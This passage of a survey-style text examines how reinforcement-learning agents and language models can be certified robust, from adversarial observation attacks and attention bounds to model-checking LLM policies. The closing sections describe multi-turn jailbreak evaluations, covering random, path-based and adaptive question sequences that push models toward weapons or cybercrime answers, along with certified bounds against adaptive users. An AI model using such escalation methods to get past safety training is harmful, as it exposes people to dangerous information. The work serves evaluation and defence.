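An average can also hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that penalises variation in the total reward X:

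(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0.

Suppose one agent always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their means are equal, but with β = −0.2 the second agent scores 2.8. A more negative β penalises the variation more heavily. The certificate is a lower bound on this score under attack, again for the smoothed policy.

To derive it, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary disturbs only the first observation, citing Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case when the budget is measured as the square root of the summed squares, so the assumption is harmless for that measure. But Li and colleagues also state their framework for other measures, including sums of higher powers, where spreading the disturbance helps the adversary. With fourth powers and one reading per step, an adversary that spreads its budget over 100 steps achieves 3.2 times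 the B of one that uses it all at once. This problem does not arise in the experiments, which use only absolute values and squares.

They compared policies trained with different degrees of risk aversion on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, but too much lowered it. In Lunar Lander, the bound improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. An overly cautious policy wastes money on repairs.

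*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how far the smoothed and deployed agents can differ. Four robots must reach their goals on a shared 8×8 grid. The recommended policy succeeds 95% of the time on clean observations, but smoothing lowers this to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the policy without noise, uses the certified radius only to compare training methods, and states this limitation clearly.

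The radius can be misleading even for comparing methods. The policy with the largest average radius, 0.207, succeeded only 57.5% of the time on clean observations and 0.8% under the worst attack. The recommended policy had a radius of 0.141 and succeeded 77.5% of the time under the worst attack. Tests with known attacks cannot reliably replace a certificate either. A one-step attack reduced the unprotected policy's success rate to 2.5%, while a multi-step attack of the same size, restarted five times, left it at 72.5%. Testing with only the multi-step attack would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

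### Corrupted observations can make memory necessary

Ahmed's training method builds on the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. In this model, the environment's true state evolves as usual, but an adversary changes what the agent observes. If the adversary can make two states look alike, an agent that would otherwise see the full state faces partial observability, and a policy with memory may do better than one without.

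Suppose a lamp at the start of a corridor gives a reading of 4 if the correct turn is left and −4 if it is right. A weaker lamp at the junction gives 1 or −1 in the same two cases. Without disturbances, an agent can ignore the first lamp and turn according to the second. If an adversary can change every reading by up to 1, it can change either junction reading to 0, so an agent without memory is right only half the time when both turns are equally likely. An agent that remembers the first reading and turns according to its sign is always right, because that reading stays between 3 and 5 or between −5 and −3.

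Some training methods add a penalty that keeps the agent's choice nearly the same for all similar observations. Such a penalty cannot solve this problem because the readings 1 and −1 require different turns and the adversary can move both to 0.

Making this agent robust therefore means giving it a memory, which changes how an engineer has to verify it. For the original agent, it was enough to check the single-input property that it turns left when the junction reading is positive and right when it is negative. The robust agent can get the same reading of 0 after two different histories and has to turn left after one and right after the other, so the engineer has to work out its feasible hidden states, as with the earlier corridor agent.

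### Which disturbances to guard against

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that this line of work protects agents against the wrong changes. Standard attacks and defences limit how much the pixel values may change. Korkmaz instead applied simple changes that can be made without knowledge of the policy, such as rotating, shifting or blurring the image or adjusting its brightness. The damage scale runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, for a drop to the game's minimum score. In the Atari game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for a computed attack. The rotated images were also closer to the originals on a measure designed to match human perception.

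Agents trained adversarially to resist small pixel changes sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. Over a range of brightness changes, one such agent failed completely while an ordinary agent was barely affected. Korkmaz concludes that training for robustness to bounded pixel changes can reduce robustness to natural ones, and that researchers should define robustness more broadly.

The evidence that adversarial training makes agents more fragile is mixed. One comparison covers an ordinary agent and two adversarially trained ones under six changes of fixed strength in two games. Higher values are worse, and most are above 0.95, so the agents rarely coped. All four values below 0.95 belong to adversarially trained agents. The clearest case is blurring in BankHeist, where one of them scored 0.003 and the ordinary agent scored 0.983. Korkmaz's stronger evidence for fragility comes from varying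 the strength of the changes, because the ordinary agent often tolerated stronger ones.

A defender of certificates can also reply that they never covered such changes. The certificates are correct, but they give almost no information about the effect of brightness. An Atari frame in these experiments has 84 × 84 pixels with values from 0 to 255. Raising every pixel in a single frame by one level is invisible to a person, but it requires a budget B of √7056 = 84 levels. With noise of σ = 25.5 levels, the larger setting in Wang and colleagues' Atari experiments, B/σ is 3.3, and a 95% success rate without an attack becomes a guarantee of only 5%.

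This reply defends the proofs but concedes Korkmaz's main point, because an engineer who reads "certified robust" may well expect the agent to cope with a slightly brighter screen. A better objective would describe the disturbances the engineer expects. Korkmaz's brightness changes replace each pixel value s with αs + β, so a verifier could search over two numbers instead of 7,056 separate pixels. If a camera stays too dim for a whole run, the objective should also hold α and β fixed within each run, like the tank's unknown but constant inflow.

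## Transformers and language-model agents that read their own history

A recurrent agent compresses the past into a hidden state of fixed length, whereas a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can take the past directly as input. This input is a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols). For an agent, it can contain every observation and action so far, and for a chatbot, it contains the conversation. The verifier then has no hidden state to account for, because the history is an ordinary input.

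### Properties that mention the past

This solves the first problem in the corridor, where no choice of forbidden actions at the junction could express the requirement. For a transformer, X can contain every history that starts with a left cue and ends at the junction, and Y can contain the right turn. A second triple covers the right cue. Both triples are single-input properties, and together they state the requirement exactly.

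But X should contain only histories that the agent can bring about. Suppose the agent always walks forward, and X also includes histories in which it paced back and forth before reaching the junction. The network was never trained on such histories, so the agent may turn the wrong way after one of them. The verifier would then report a spurious counterexample.

A single history is easier to check for feasibility than a hidden vector. If the policy is deterministic, each action in the history must be the one the policy chooses given everything before it, so an engineer can check the actions by rerunning the policy on each shorter history. The engineer needs a model of the environment only to check the observations.

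Checking every history is much harder because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and text allows far more of them than a handful of possible observations does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible outputs as |V|^L, where |V| is the vocabulary size in tokens and L is the output length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token replies, and each can lead to a different next message.

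The automatic searches for invariants and lassos rely on earlier situations recurring, so they also fail when the transformer reads its complete history, which grows at every step and therefore never repeats. If the transformer reads only the most recent L tokens, its input can repeat, but there are again up to |V|^L possible inputs.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer combines the entries of a history through attention. For the current position, it computes a query vector q, and for each entry i a key vector k_i and a value v_i. The score s_i = q·k_i determines how much entry i counts. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

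w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T)), output = w_1 v_1 + … + w_T v_T.

Attention cannot be split into finitely many linear pieces, as a ReLU network can, because the exponential is curved everywhere and the formula multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, q by k_i and w_i by v_i. The mixed-integer encoding that is exact for ReLU networks can therefore only approximate attention.

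A verifier can still compute sound bounds, but they may be loose. Suppose every score lies between −1 and 1 and every value is 1, so the output is always 1. With two entries, each weight lies between 0.119 and 0.881. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the weights summing to 1, so it puts the output between 0.24 and 1.76. With ten entries, the same calculation gives 0.15 to 4.5. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 makes the bounds exact in this example, but when the values vary too, the verifier still has to bound the products of weights and values.

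Marzari and colleagues identify two obstacles to verification, the loss of piecewise linearity and the variable length of the histories. Many verifiers require a fixed number of inputs, so an engineer may need a separate query for each length. The survey's table lists one method as supporting transformers. That method checks single steps, and the survey does not rate it as ready for reinforcement learning.

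### Language models checked as memoryless policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, avoid these difficulties by treating the model as a black box and removing its history. In their policy, an encoder writes a prompt that describes only the current state, the language model replies, and a parser extracts an action from the reply. A fixed random seed makes the model always give the same reply to the same prompt.

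The tool starts from the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a finite Markov chain containing only the states that the policy can reach. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This probability is exact for the given model of the environment, and the method does not require bounds on attention.

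Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, an agent had to cross a 4×4 frozen lake without falling into a hole, and a trader had to avoid bankruptcy. On the lake, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The table compares the models' probabilities of failure with those of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

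| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timeout after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is correct but misleading, because the property doesn't require the agent to reach the goal. Mistral's Markov chain has four states and ten transitions, too few to include a path there. These numbers match an agent that answers "up" in every cell and slides along the top edge forever.

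The verdicts also depend on the prompt and the parser. Two of DeepSeek's replies in the taxi task contained no valid action, and the tool can substitute a default action when that happens. The taxi prompt gives only the position and fuel level, although the state also includes the passenger's location and destination.

The memoryless restriction keeps the chain small. An agent that keeps its transcript may choose differently on its second visit to a cell, so the tool would have to expand histories instead of cells. Each move on the lake has up to three outcomes, which gives up to 3.5 billion histories of 20 steps. Llama 3.2 took 13 seconds for 17 states, and at that rate checking 3.5 billion histories would take about 85 years.

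A memoryless policy can solve these tasks if the prompt contains the full state. But the proof doesn't cover the same language model when it runs in an agent that keeps its transcript, or when its replies are sampled with other seeds. Gross and colleagues state both restrictions and explain that the software they used to run the models did not expose next-token probabilities.

### The same task in one message or several

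An experiment by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, shows how much a transcript can matter. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems, and split each into short pieces. A model received either the original instruction in one message or the pieces over several turns, with at most one new piece per turn. Another language model played the user. They tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction and condition, and generated more than 200,000 conversations.

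Models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction was split over several turns. (A figure caption in the paper gives 35%, but the individual models' results average 39%.) Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did not itself cause the drop.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the scores for each instruction fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after the user had supplied the details.

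One variant closely resembles the corridor problem, where the same observation follows different histories. After the usual conversation, the user restated all the pieces in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this variant, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces in a single message with no prior conversation. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so testing the model on that message alone would have overstated its performance in the conversation.

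Removing as much randomness from GPT-4o's replies as the software allows reduced the gap between good and bad runs to 2.8 points when the instruction came in one message, but the gap stayed at around 30 points when it came over several turns.

Newer models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an undated news report, says that when Laban's team repeated the experiment, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on a maths task, so the weakness may be largely due to how models are trained.

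In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and again found a drop whose size depended on the model and the task. To test whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to the drop, they replayed the recorded user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and let the model answer the last message again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with one as long as the original reply, so shortening the history does not explain the effect.

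They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Chance may account for some of the improvements, because each conversation had gone badly the first time and was tested with about six separate replacements. The model would also be unlikely to produce the edited histories itself. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive a model is to its history, not how often real conversations fail.

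All of these are ordinary tests. They show that performance depends on history, but they give no bound for conversations that nobody sampled.

### Bounds for randomly chosen conversations

To get a bound, an engineer can apply statistical model checking to conversations, which requires a probability distribution over them. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define several such distributions for conversations that might lead a model to give dangerous information. For each of 68 scenarios about weapons or cybercrime, they generated 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then drew questions in four ways:

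- Random: each question is equally likely, and some come with a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safety training.
- Path: each question is linked to the one before it.
- Targeted path: the last question must also be close to the harmful goal.
- Adaptive: the next question tends to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused.

For each scenario and method, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was harmful, and computed an exact 95% confidence interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the cybercrime scenarios.

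| Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.721 to 0.935 | 0.028 to 0.205 |
| Path | 0.472 to 0.753 | 0.123 to 0.371 |
| Targeted path | 0.543 to 0.813 | 0.195 to 0.467 |
| Adaptive | 0.543 to 0.813 | 0.195 to 0.467 |

The random method was the most harmful for DeepSeek-R1 and the least harmful for Claude Sonnet 4, although it drew on the same questions for both. Each model's failure rate therefore depends on how the conversations are chosen. The adaptive method also complicates comparisons, because a model's refusals influence which questions it receives next.

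An upper limit on the probability of harm gives little assurance against a determined attacker. If one sequence in a million always works, random sampling will almost never find it, but an attacker who knows it will succeed every time. Wang and colleagues reason that some harmful conversation exists for any language model, so they estimate a probability instead of asking whether one exists. They also write that a lower limit of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the possible sequences cause harm. This follows only if every sequence is equally likely, and choosing uniformly among linked questions doesn't ensure that.

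The intervals are wide because the samples are small. Even with no harmful reply in 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1%. The intervals also rely on GPT-4o's labels of which replies are harmful and do not account for its mistakes.

For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit was more than 0.05 above the share of single questions that led to harm in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and method. Some of this gap comes from comparing a rate per run with a rate per step, since a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. But history also has a real effect, because Wang and colleagues found questions that a model refused when asked alone but answered in the middle of a conversation.

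Writing down the distribution precisely is part of the work. *Lumos* (2025) proposes a programming language for such specifications. The paper includes examples of ordinary Python programs that Claude wrote for the same purpose, which contain unnecessary and possibly wrong confidence interval calculations.

### A bound against adaptive users

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, aim for a bound that holds for every permitted choice of user messages. Their adversary sees the conversation so far and may change a few characters of each reference message, five in the main experiments. If p is the lowest probability, over all safe conversations and permitted messages, that a conversation is still safe after one more turn, then a conversation that starts safe stays safe for k turns with probability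 at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this guarantees a probability of only 36% after 20 turns.

To improve on this, they introduce β, the probability that a conversation stays safe and also keeps a certain share of its distance from unsafe territory. β must hold for every safe conversation and every permitted adversary. They claim that β^k is the better bound when β exceeds p. But by their own definitions β cannot exceed p, because staying safe and keeping the distance can't be more likely than staying safe. They estimate β at 0.79 and p at 0.78 for a Llama 2 model, so at least one estimate must be wrong.

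A second technique divides conversations into clusters and bounds the safety of each cluster and of the moves between them. Liu and colleagues derived the clusters from 500 safe conversations and acknowledge that an attack may take a conversation outside them. They estimated the safety of each cluster from 100 samples, but the theorem requires the worst case in the cluster, which a sample can easily miss.

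For GPT-4o, the method gives a "certified" probability of 0.55 of staying safe for five turns and 0.32 for ten. In tests with a gradually escalating attack, the model stayed safe for five turns in 78% of conversations and for ten turns in 62%. Liu and colleagues take these results as confirmation of the bounds, but a stronger attack could push the rates below them. The theorem that multiplies worst-case probabilities is proven, but the GPT-4o values put into it are estimates. Even with exact values, the guarantee would cover only small edits to the reference messages, not a user rewriting a whole sentence.
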